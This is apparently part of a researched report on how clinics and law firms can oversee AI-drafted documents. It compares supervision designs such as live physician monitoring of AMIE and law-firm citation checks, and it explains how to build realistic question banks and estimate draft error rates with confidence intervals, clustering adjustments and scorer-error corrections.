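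These results come from a simulation by Google employees, who list many of its limits. The cases were not representative of a real practice, the overseers had no training for the task, and text chat is an unusual way for clinicians to work. Stutz and Harris (2025) add in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that the workflow suited the AI and probably led the study to underestimate the clinicians significantly. The comparison of AMIE with clinicians is therefore weak evidence about who takes a better history. The comparison of AMIE's drafts before and after editing is less affected by this problem because it uses the same cases and drafts. It does not support the assumption that an experienced physician's edits will improve a good draft.

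### A physician in every conversation

The Boston patients talked to AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. At the end of the conversation, AMIE listed possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their doctor. One of seven internal medicine specialists followed each conversation from beginning to end through a video call with a shared screen, but nobody approved the diagnoses before AMIE gave them to the patient. The supervisor had to stop the chat if there was a risk of harm to the patient or others, if the AI caused the patient serious distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it.

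The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations and made remarks to patients three times. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

No chats were stopped, but AMIE could still have made mistakes. Its leading diagnosis matched the final one for 55 of the 98 patients who went on to their appointment, though its full list included the final diagnosis for 88. A wrong leading diagnosis was a reason to stop the chat only if it seemed dangerous. The study excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints and people who needed emergency care. Patients knew that a physician was watching, which may have changed how they behaved. Halfway through, the researchers switched to a faster model because of delays, so each model had only about 50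 conversations.

A physician had to give the supervision full attention for as long as the patient typed, and then during a debriefing in which the physician corrected any errors. If each conversation took 20 minutes, the hundred conversations would have needed about 33 hours of physician time, without the debriefings, and produced three remarks. Patients still had an appointment with their own doctor. Brodeur and colleagues call this supervision "resource intensive" and suggest that it can serve as a gold standard for safety oversight.

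Screen sharing also affected who could take part, because it required a laptop or desktop computer. Patients who had only a phone were left out, and about 7% of those who enrolled couldn't finish because of problems with their devices. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent-care patients, more than half of whom are over 60. Supervisors reported that older patients often needed more time because they typed slowly and had longer medical histories. A clinic that supervised everyone this way would therefore spend the most physician time on older patients, who were underrepresented in the study.

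The appointment was a second safeguard, but a less reliable one. The treating physician was supposed to read the transcript beforehand, but in 16 of the 60 surveys returned, physicians said they had not had the chance. Research staff had to store each transcript securely and email it, which took time. Some physicians also disliked preparing for the same patient twice. Two patients missed their appointment, though both saw their doctor later and came to no harm. An organisation that relies on a later check should track whether it took place.

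Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that the study had no control group, so it cannot show whether patients did better than they would have without AMIE. Google has since planned a randomised study with the US healthcare provider Included Health, subject to ethics approval. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced it in February in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. Live supervision makes most sense as a temporary measure, while an organisation learns which conversations need it.

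### The chain in a law firm

A law firm usually divides approval of a brief among several people. A drafter writes the text and checks its authorities, a citation checker checks them again, and a partner reads the brief and signs it. In principle, this is a stronger design than either AMIE arrangement, because an error has to get past three people.

The emergency motion in the Prince Global case got past the drafters' own check, the citation review, and the signature. In its letter to the judge, Sullivan & Cromwell admitted failures at the first two.

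The citation review is the more important failure. Firms should expect drafters on urgent deadlines to skip checks sometimes, which is why a separate review exists. The errors were also not especially hard to find. The motion misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. The Code is the central statute in the field, and a checker could have compared the quotation with it in a minute. The review also missed mistakes that the firm attributed to people, so it would probably have failed on a brief written without AI.

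Three people offer much more protection than one only if each checks the work independently. Suppose 100 briefs still contain false citations after the drafter finishes, and a checker catches 60 of them. If the partner also looks up the cited authorities and catches half of the remaining 40, 20 go out, but if the partner trusts the checker and reads only for style and argument, nearly all 40 do.

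People sometimes rely on a review step that does not exist. In *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, Brinsa describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm whose side submitted non-existent authorities across eight filings. She had wrongly believed that her AI tool was connected to the firm's subscription to Westlaw, a legal database, and ran its own citation check. Brinsa also describes a federal government lawyer who told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake. Checking a document does not help if the lawyer then files a different version.

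A firm can guard against all of this by building on the *Lifetime Well* arrangement, in which copies of the authorities accompany the brief. If the checker also records the supporting page for each citation, the partner can easily see when an entry is missing. After the check, the firm locks the text. If anyone later changes a citation or a statement of law, that passage goes back to the checker. Lawyers will be tempted to skip the lock and the recheck, mainly because these steps leave less flexibility in the last hours before a deadline.

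### The designs compared

The table compares these designs with the Groningen hospital's arrangement, in which a physician edits a drafted reply before sending it.

| Design | What it can stop | What it delays | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician edits a drafted reply (Groningen) | Any error the physician notices before sending | The reply, until the physician opens the message | Facts missing from the record on screen |
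| Model takes the history, physician approves all advice (guardrailed AMIE) | A wrong diagnosis, plan or message before the patient reads it | All individual advice, including urgent advice unless there is an exception | Questions the model never asked; advice that slips past the guardrail |
| Physician watches live (AMIE in Boston) | A conversation that is becoming harmful or distressing | The conversation, until a supervisor is free | Wrong suggestions that don't seem dangerous; statements the patient has already read |
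| Physician rates each reply within 15 minutes (Mo) | Further harm from a bad reply or conversation | The correction, by up to 15 minutes | Omissions that no single reply reveals |
| Model refers questions it cannot answer (ASHABot) | Guesses on questions the model recognises as too hard | Only the referred questions | Confident wrong answers |
| Drafter, citation checker and signing partner | Invented or misquoted authorities, if someone opens the sources | The filing, until the checks are complete | Whatever each person assumes another has checked; changes made after the check |

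## Build a question bank that resembles real use

The amount of review these designs need depends on the draft error rate, p. An organisation can estimate p before deployment with a *question bank*, a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a way to score the answers. The organisation runs the model on the bank and calculates the share of drafts with at least one consequential error.

The estimate is accurate only if the test tasks resemble those the model will get in use and the scorers notice its errors. Published error rates for medical and legal drafting run from about 1% to more than 30%, partly because the tests differ in what they ask and what they count as an error.

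### Define the task and the errors that count

The test should give the model everything it will have in use. For replies to patients, that means the same prompt, the same extract from the patient's record and the same version of the model. For briefs, it includes any legal database the tool searches.

A team that changes its prompt has to run the question bank again, because a new prompt alone can change the results a great deal. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of 25 mock primary care consultations, then repeated the test with different prompts. One revised prompt told the model, among other things, to include every important negative finding, such as the absence of a fever. Major omissions across the 25 notes fell from 24 to 10, and major hallucinations from 4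 to 1. Another prompt told the model to list the facts in the transcript before writing the note. Compared with the same starting point, major omissions rose to 47 and major hallucinations to 25.

Asgari and colleagues call an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, which is roughly what makes an error consequential. Scorers need such a definition in writing, with examples. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues had pairs of language models grade how serious it would be to omit particular facts from a clinical note. The models' agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.18 without written criteria and 0.66 with them, although the models and the facts also differed between the two runs. A clinician from outside the study then used the criteria to grade 12 findings,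 giving 9 the same grade and differing by one grade on the other 3.

The definition also has to cover omissions. In *AI Gives Medical Advice Every Day. Who’s Checking Whether It’s Safe?*, Ballon gives the example of a mother who asks a chatbot whether acetaminophen is safe for her baby. The chatbot correctly says yes, but may not explain that infant and children's versions can have different concentrations and need different doses.

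### Draw questions from real requests

The best source of questions is the organisation's own past requests, picked at random from several months and stripped of names. The team should leave the spelling mistakes, missing details and double questions in place, because the model will have to deal with them.

A new service has no past requests to draw on. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025) describes an event at which university students and staff put questions to language models, including questions about their own health. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, ran focus groups and interviews with 20 patients and clinicians in mental health care to find out what people would ask, then had a language model write questions on those topics. This method produces realistic topics cheaply, but a model still chooses the wording.

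A random sample will contain few emergencies. If one message in 1,000 describes an emergency, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. So the team should add dangerous cases on purpose, such as the patient in the AMIE test whose vomit looked like coffee grounds, or a legal question on which a higher court has recently reversed the leading decision.

A clinic that adds rare cases to its question bank also has to label them as additions and report their results separately. Suppose it tests 500 ordinary messages and finds errors in 10 drafts, then tests 100 added emergencies and finds errors in 20. The pooled error rate is 30 in 600, or 5%. If only one message in 1,000 is an emergency, the overall rate in practice would be barely above the 2% rate for ordinary messages. Emergencies need another route because their error rate is 20%.

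### Write reference answers

Most drafting tasks have no single right answer, so a reference answer works best as a list of what the draft must and must not contain. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) used two groups of doctors to prepare reference answers. Three doctors wrote ten cases and revised each until they all agreed on how urgently the patient needed care. Four others, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions they would consider. For every case, their lists included the condition the first group had based it on. A case would have been too unclear to use if their lists had missed that condition.

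Documents that professionals have already written can be unreliable references. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. More than half of the discrepancies in the first collection were missing facts. A scorer who trusted such a note could mark a model's draft wrong for recording something the clinician had left out.

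Fox and colleagues instead listed the facts in each transcript. When they tried this method on consultations they had written themselves, it recovered 646 of 650 known facts. A good note can leave out some facts to be concise, so someone has to mark which ones matter.

Citations are easier, because the scorer can look up each one and needs no reference answer.

### Three question banks and their error rates

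ClinIQLink, a project of the US National Library of Medicine, builds its questions from textbooks. Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026), in *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, gave passages from public-domain medical textbooks to Llama-70B-Instruct, an openly available model. The model wrote a question and an answer from each passage, and medically trained reviewers checked each pair against its passage. Of 5,543 pairs, 19.7% contained a hallucination, even though the model had been given the source text. The reviewers also gave 98.8% of the pairs the top score for relevance to general practice, so the relevance score did not indicate whether a pair was correct.

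The 19.7% rate is for writing test questions, a task clinics don't need a model to do, and it used a broad definition that included irrelevant content. When the project later had several models answer the checked questions, the hallucination rate was 9.3% for a model of the same size and 27.1% for a much smaller one. The method gives every answer a source paragraph that a reviewer can check in about two minutes, but its questions are less like real use because patients don't write like textbooks.

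The clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues tested are closer to real work. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, at £5 per note. They marked sentences that the transcript did not support and relevant statements that the note left out, and graded each error as major or minor. A senior clinician settled disagreements. Over 18 rounds of 25 notes, 1.47% of the 12,999 sentences in the notes were hallucinations, and 44% of these were major. The notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, and 16.7% of these omissions were major. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the section with the next steps for colleagues and patients.

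These averages mix good and bad prompts and apparently include a round of notes that clinicians wrote for comparison, so they don't describe any one system. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which was testing prompts for its own product.

A legal example is *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), in which Liu, Stammbach and Henderson of Princeton worked backwards from court filings containing AI-invented citations to 92 prompts that could have produced the filings. One prompt gives a woman's reasons for being unable to pay court fees and asks for an objection to a ruling against her, with relevant cases. The team gave the prompts to eight successive default models from the free version of ChatGPT and looked up the more than 8,000 resulting citations in two legal databases.

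About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version of 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. A citation counted as false only if the case did not exist or had a different name. These rates are lower bounds on citation errors because they exclude real cases cited for something they never held. Checking has also become harder because newer models cite more cases per document, and less famous ones.

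The prompts may overstate the rate for a law firm because they come from filings that had already gone wrong, some of them filed by people without a lawyer. A firm whose tool searches a legal database should expect a different result.

| Test | Task | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colelough and colleagues | Write a question and answer from a textbook passage | False, irrelevant or unsupported content | 19.7% of pairs |
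| Asgari and colleagues | Write a note from a consultation transcript | Unsupported sentence in the note; relevant statement left out | 1.47% of note sentences; 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Liu and colleagues (Princeton) | Draft a court document from the facts of a case | Citation to a case that does not exist or has another name | 1.23% of citations (best GPT-4o); 6.57% (GPT-5.1) |

The draft error rate, p, counts whole documents, so none of these figures is p. If each model answered each prompt once, the legal test produced about 11 citations per document. If every citation had an independent 1.23% chance of being false, 13% of documents with 11 citations would contain at least one false citation. At 6.57%, 53% would. The true shares are probably lower if false citations cluster in the same documents, and higher for a model that cites more cases.

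The 84 major hallucinations and 286 major omissions in the 450 clinical notes add up to 370 major errors. If no note had more than one, 82% of the notes would contain a major error, but the share would be far lower if the errors clustered in a few notes. In the round with the fewest major errors, the 25 notes had two major hallucinations and no major omissions, so one or two notes (4% to 8%) were affected. An organisation that builds its own question bank should record which document each error is in from the start.

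More recent results on medical notes do give failure rates per document. In August 2026 Fox and colleagues reported testing three commercial note-writing products on the same 142 consultations. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one verified failure, most often missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. Two of the products recorded a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations. The rate was 24.8% after excluding invented dates and identity details, since a link to the patient's record would have supplied the correct ones. Not every failure would harm a patient, and Fox works for Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems and so benefits from demand for such tests. Even so, these products are already in use, and their failure rate is much higher than a buyer might expect from a figure of 1.47%.

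The newest model that the Princeton test used for legal drafting was GPT-5.1. The team used a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, only to check citations. A firm that drafts with a newer model than GPT-5.1 has to run its own test. The rate rose after GPT-4o, which is a reason not to assume it has fallen since.

The team also counted over 1,000 court filings with false citations, partly from a public database, and found that the number grows every year. This count can't replace a test because it includes only filings in which someone noticed the error, and because nobody knows how many filings AI has helped to write.

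### Choose scorers and measure their agreement

People who score long answers miss many errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers marked the sections that contained errors, and their agreement was 0.15 on a scale similar to kappa.

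Cecil and Freedman then asked medical experts and professional fact-checkers to recheck 834 sections. These were mostly sections on which the first reviewers had disagreed with one another or with GPT-5, which had also looked for errors. In 70% of the comparisons, a first reviewer had passed a section in which the medical expert found an error. The reverse happened in under 3%. Someone had already questioned nearly all of these sections, so reviewers would miss errors in a smaller share of ordinary text. But the first reviewers missed errors much more often than they reported false ones, so a bank with one scorer per draft will usually underestimate p.

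The second opinions were also open to dispute. Two medical experts judging the same section agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time.

Teams often have two people score each draft and a third settle their disagreements, as Asgari and colleagues did, but this misses errors that both scorers overlook. It would be better to also send the third person some of the drafts that both scorers passed, along with anything an automated checker flags. The team can then estimate how many errors its scorers miss and correct p accordingly.

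The rule for combining scores can matter as much as the choice of scorers. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions that software had found in AI-written summaries of hospital stays. At least one clinician considered 56.4% of them clinically meaningful, and both considered 28.4% meaningful. Counting an omission when either clinician considers it meaningful thus gives about twice as many as requiring both to agree. For a dangerous task, it is safer to count an error if either scorer sees one, and to publish both figures.

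In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people scored AI answers about health. Panels usually had five members or fewer, many researchers devised their own scoring rules, and terms such as "accuracy" had no common definition. A hospital therefore can't simply compare a vendor's score with one from another study.

A language model can score thousands of drafts cheaply, but the result may depend on which model does the scoring. Liu, Qiu and colleagues had three small models judge the same answers to mental health questions, for example on whether an answer advised the patient to seek medical care. The models' judgments agreed little more than chance would predict, with an average kappa of 0.118. One model's scores showed that answers advised care more often when the question lacked detail, while another's showed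 the opposite, and both results were statistically significant. Larger models may agree better, but the test is a good reason to use several judges and publish how far they agree.

Model judges are also much worse at noticing omissions than at noticing added or altered facts. Fox and colleagues gave eight versions of such a judge pairs of notes that differed in one fact. The judges scored the flawed note below the sound one in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained an added or altered fact, but in 50% to 63% when it lacked a fact. Guessing would give 50%. A team that scores its bank with a model should therefore have people check for omissions, using the list of facts from the reference answer.

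### Keep the bank out of the training data

A model trained on a question and its answer can repeat the answer without being able to handle a similar case. Colelough and colleagues cite research that found GPT-4 did far better on books it had memorised than on new text. Their own questions are new, but the textbooks are public, so a model may have been trained on the passages. Bean and colleagues avoided the problem by writing new cases.

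An organisation's own past requests have usually never been public, so the model is less likely to have been trained on them. To keep it that way, the team should not publish the question bank or paste it into consumer chatbots, and the contract with the model's supplier should rule out training on the organisation's inputs. The team should also add new questions regularly.

The team can also spoil a bank by tuning its prompt to the cases in it. If the team rewrites its prompt 18 times and tests each version on the same 25 cases, the final prompt will perform better on those cases than on others. The team can avoid this by setting aside part of the bank, tuning the prompt on the rest, and using the reserved part only once, for the final estimate.

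### Why a good score may not carry over to use

Even new questions with good reference answers can mislead if the model gets different information in use. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested 34 models on RadSaFE-200, a bank of 200 multiple-choice questions in radiology. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement, and the researchers counted a choice of one of these as a high-risk error. They then varied the information that came with each question:

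| Information given to the model | Correct answers | High-risk errors |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% |
| Short explanation by a clinician who knew the answer | 94.1% | 2.6% |
| The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% |
| Passages from an online radiology reference | 76.0% | 9.6% |
| Report from a multi-step search of the same reference | 78.1% | 10.3% |

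Adding a single distracting sentence raised high-risk errors by about a third but lowered accuracy by less than two points. The multi-step search gave more correct answers than the simple one but also more high-risk errors, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have picked the more dangerous setup. Real patient records contain many distracting sentences, so a question bank that supplies a tidy summary will probably underestimate p.

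High-risk errors were also concentrated in a few questions. When the models had only the question, they made high-risk errors in 53% to 97% of cases on each of the 15 worst questions. Those 15 accounted for at least a third of the total, and without them the overall rate would have been below 9% instead of 12%. A small bank can easily include too many or too few such questions.

The form of the question matters too. When Colelough and colleagues reversed questions, for instance by asking which tuberculosis drug is not safe for a patient with HIV instead of which is safe, models hallucinated 6% to 9% more. Asked for all the reasons not to prescribe the diabetes drug metformin, six of eight models left out true reasons or added unsupported ones. Patients and lawyers often ask both kinds of question, so a bank should include them. Multiple-choice questions also have the drawback of showing the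 model the right answer, which it has to produce itself when drafting a letter.

Performance drops most when real people describe the problem. Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of the ten cases, decide what care they needed and name the conditions that might explain it. Some consulted one of three language models from 2024, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home, most often a search engine or a health website. Given the full text of a case, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, the models mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of cases. The participants who used the models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than those without a model.

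Some of the loss came from what people typed. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

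Two cheaper tests failed to predict these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which participants using those models scored below 20%. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and it did poorly on different cases than they did.

The participants were not ill, the models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The study also tested people who used a model on their own, whereas a doctor who reviews a draft can spot bad advice or ask the patient for more detail. But a doctor's drafting tool receives the same kind of incomplete message. If a clinic's staff tidy the messages before adding them to the question bank, they remove one of the main causes of error from the test.

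Before relying on the score, an organisation can run the model on live requests for a few weeks without releasing the drafts, while staff answer as usual. The scorers who marked the question bank drafts then mark a random sample of these, using the same definition of an error. If the error rate is clearly higher than on the question bank, the team should use the higher rate and add to the bank the kinds of request that caused the difference.

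## Estimate how often the model errs from the test results

A scored question bank gives a raw error rate, such as 3 bad drafts in 300. The error rate for drafts in actual use, p, may be quite different. The 300 questions are only a sample of possible requests. Some of the questions may be near-copies of others, hard cases may be over-represented, and the scorers make mistakes. A team can allow for each of these problems with a spreadsheet formula.

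*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a bank from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Since p concerns the wider population, its margin of error has to account for which questions happened to be in the bank.

### Put an interval around the result

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose ranges contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. If s is the observed share of bad drafts and n the number of questions, the textbook formula is

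s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

For 3 errors in 300, the normal-approximation (Wald) 95% confidence interval is −0.1% to 2.1%, although an error rate can't be negative. For no errors in 300, it is 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved that the model never errs.

Miller (*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, 2024) recommends using the central limit theorem (CLT) to calculate confidence intervals for tests with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions and found that this method usually makes the interval too narrow. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. That figure is for simulated models with accuracies spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the method does much worse when errors are rare. If a model errs in 1% of drafts, a test of 100 questions has a 37% chance of finding no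 errors, and the formula then gives an interval that contains only zero.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead, or a Bayesian one that performs about as well. With z = 1.96, the Wilson limits are

[s + z²/2n ± (z/2n) × √(4ns(1 − s) + z²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The added z² terms move the centre of the interval away from zero and keep its width from collapsing. For 3 errors in 300, s is 0.01 and the formula becomes

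(0.0164 ± 0.0130) ÷ 1.0128, or about 0.3% to 2.9%.

A clinic that drafts 10,000 replies a month could therefore have about 34 to 290 bad drafts. If it plans its review around the 1% figure, it may prepare for only a third of the errors it will get, so the upper limit is safer to use.

### When the test finds no errors

If the model errs at rate p, the chance that n unrelated questions produce no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one at which this chance falls to 5%, which is approximately

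p = 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. For 300 questions it gives an upper limit of 1%, and a model that errs 1% of the time would make no errors on 300 questions in 4.9% of tests. The Wilson formula gives a higher limit of 1.3% because it allows a 2.5% chance of being wrong on each side, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% on the upper side.

Drug regulators use the same rule when a side effect doesn't appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. If only 30 of the 300 questions describe emergencies and the model gets them all right, its error rate on emergencies could still be about 10%.

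To show that p is below 1 in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 questions without a single error. An error during the test raises the number:

| Rate to rule out | Questions needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 95 | 126 |
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 950 | 1,260 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |

A team should choose the size of the test in advance. If the team finds an error, rewrites the prompt, and removes the failed case from the count, the remaining clean results no longer support the limits in the table.

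Even a good model will often fail a test that allows no errors. A model with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the 1 in 1,000 rate to be ruled out, has only a 22% chance of producing 3,000 clean drafts. Scoring 3,000 notes would also cost £15,000 at the £5 per note that Asgari and colleagues paid their doctors. Few clinics or law firms will be able to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 before deployment, and a vendor that promises such a rate should be able to show a test of this size.

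### Convert errors per statement into errors per document

Some tests report errors per sentence or citation, but a reviewer approves whole documents. If each statement has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the share of 20-statement documents with at least one error is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

Errors often cluster, though. If a model misreads which drug a patient takes, it may repeat the mistake in the history, the assessment and the plan. A 1% rate in 20-statement documents means an average of 0.2 errors per document, and the share of documents affected is

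average errors per document ÷ average errors in each bad document

If each bad document contains five errors, 0.2 ÷ 5 = 4% of documents are bad. The share could be as high as 20%, if no document has more than one error, or as low as 1%, if every statement in a bad document is wrong. A rate per statement therefore leaves p uncertain by a factor of 20 unless the team also knows how the errors cluster.

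Counting statements also makes the test look bigger than it is. Three hundred notes with 20 statements each contain 6,000 statements, but the sample size for p is still 300. A team that enters 6,000 in the Wilson formula will get too narrow an interval if errors cluster in the same notes.

### Allow for related questions

Question banks often contain several versions of the same case. A team might write 100 questions and word each in five ways to imitate different patients. The model then produces 500 drafts, but if it fails on one wording of a question, it will probably fail on others.

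Statisticians measure this similarity with the intra-cluster correlation, which is 0 if the wordings are no more alike than unrelated questions and 1 if they always give the same result. At an error rate of 1%, a correlation of 0.5 means that when the model fails on one wording, it fails on any other wording of the same question about half the time. Medical researchers face the same problem when they recruit many patients from each clinic, and *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the standard adjustment, the *design effect*:

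1 + (m − 1) × correlation

Here m is the number of drafts per group. With five wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 500 drafts carry as much information as about 167 unrelated ones (500 ÷ 3). If the model made five errors, the Wilson interval would run from 0.4% to 2.3% with n = 500, but from about 0.2% to 4.0% with n = 167. If it made none, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1.8% instead of 0.6%.

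Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models on two public tests. MGSM has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Allowing for the grouping made the standard error, which determines the width of the interval, 1.88 times as large. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 within each group, so the 2,500 questions give about as much information as 700 unrelated ones. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text. Its standard error tripled, so its questions give only about as much information as 1,000 unrelated ones.

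Messages from the same patient form a group in a clinic's bank, as do motions from the same lawsuit in a law firm's. The team should record each question's group and estimate the correlation within groups from the results. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can calculate standard errors for grouped questions, but they are unreliable with small banks. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the adjusted textbook intervals were too narrow, and that only a Bayesian model that included the grouping was accurate at every size they tried. A team with few groups should ask a statistician to fit such a model, or draw unrelated questions from the start.

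### Run each question several times

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce a sound draft on one run and a bad one on the next. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four small models 876 harmful requests, 20 times each, at different settings. The decision to refuse, partly comply or comply changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Decisions changed for 5% to 12% of requests even at temperature zero, the setting that minimises randomness, although some of these changes came from the model that classified the answers. These results show that a single run can reveal little about a borderline question, though the percentages are for refusals by small models and don't carry over to errors in medical notes.

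Repeated runs help a team distinguish consistent errors from erratic ones. Suppose one model always fails on 1% of questions and answers the rest correctly, while another fails one time in ten on 10% of questions and answers the rest correctly. Both have an error rate of 1%, and a single run of 300 questions would show about three errors for either. After ten runs, the consistent model would have failed about three questions ten times each, while the erratic one would have failed about 20 questions, most of them only once or twice. The team might fix the consistent model's errors with a better prompt or send those questions to a person. The erratic model's errors would be harder to predict from the question.

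NIST found a similar contrast between two public tests on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On questions about tables of data, the models' results were fairly consistent from run to run but varied a lot between questions. When the models judged whether arguments were logically valid, their results varied more from run to run and less between questions.

Repetition also makes the estimate more precise, but only to a point. Miller divides the variance of the average score into the variation between questions, B, and the average variation between runs of the same question, W. With n questions and K runs of each, the standard error is

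√((B + W/K)/n)

More runs reduce only the W term. For the two imaginary models, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Test | Consistent model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| 300 questions, one run each | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 300 questions, ten runs each | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 3,000 questions, one run each | 0.18 | 0.18 |

If every draft takes the same effort to score, new questions therefore improve the estimate at least as much as repeated runs. Repetition makes sense when good questions are scarce, as they usually are when doctors have to write the reference answers. But 3,000 clean drafts from 300 questions don't show that p is below 1 in 1,000, since those 300 may not include the questions on which the model always fails.

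The test should use the same temperature as the deployed system. Setting it to zero would let the team run each question only once, but it changes the model's behaviour, so Miller advises against it unless the team will use that setting in practice. In Miller's worked example with true-or-false questions, setting the temperature to zero raises the average score from 67% to 75%.

### Weight the results by real use

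If a bank contains extra difficult cases, the team has to weight the error rate for each group of questions by that group's share of real requests. Suppose that 90% of a clinic's real requests are routine, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 10% are complex, with a rate of 8%. The rate in use is

0.90 × 0.5% + 0.10 × 8% = 1.25%

Without the weights, a bank split evenly between the two would report 4.25%, more than three times as much.

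The weights also determine which questions reduce the uncertainty most. With 400 questions of each kind, the clinic would find about 2 errors in the routine group and 32 in the complex group. The Wilson interval for the routine group is 0.1% to 1.8%, and if the true rate were at the upper end, the overall error rate in use would be 2.4%. The complex group's interval is wider, at 5.7% to 11.1%, but a true rate at its upper end would put the overall rate at only 1.6%. To narrow the overall estimate, the clinic should add routine questions, even though they rarely produce an error.

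If complex requests grew from 10% to 20% of the total, the error rate in use would rise from 1.25% to 2% without any change in the model. The clinic can recalculate p each month from the current mix of requests without running the test again.

### Correct for the scorer's mistakes

So far, the calculations have assumed that the scorer is always right. A scorer's *sensitivity*, Se, is the share of bad drafts that it flags, and its *specificity*, Sp, is the share of sound drafts that it passes. The share of all drafts flagged, f, includes correct flags and false alarms:

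f = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives

f = p × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

and solving for p gives

p = (f + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978. Suppose a language model flags 6% of drafts, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. Then

p = (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.77 = 3.9%

Of 10,000 drafts, about 390 would be bad, and the scorer would flag 312 of them. It would also flag 288 of the 9,610 sound drafts. Nearly half of its 600 flags would be false alarms because sound drafts far outnumber bad ones.

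The correction can also raise the estimate. With this scorer, the raw rate is too low when p is above 13%, because missed errors then outnumber false alarms. Below 13%, the reverse is true.

The team has to measure sensitivity and specificity on drafts that experts have also marked, because even a small difference in specificity can change the estimate substantially. In the example, a specificity of 99% would give an estimate of 6.3%, and 95% would give 1.3%. At 94%, false alarms alone would explain every flag, and the estimate would be zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a classifier that wrongly flagged 3 of 94 cases, a specificity of 96.8%. The Wilson interval for its false-alarm rate runs from 1.1% to 9.0%, so with a calibration set of that size, a flagged share of 6% would be compatible with no errors.

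Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes this uncertainty. If experts have marked m₁ bad drafts and m₀ sound ones, the standard error is approximately

√[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

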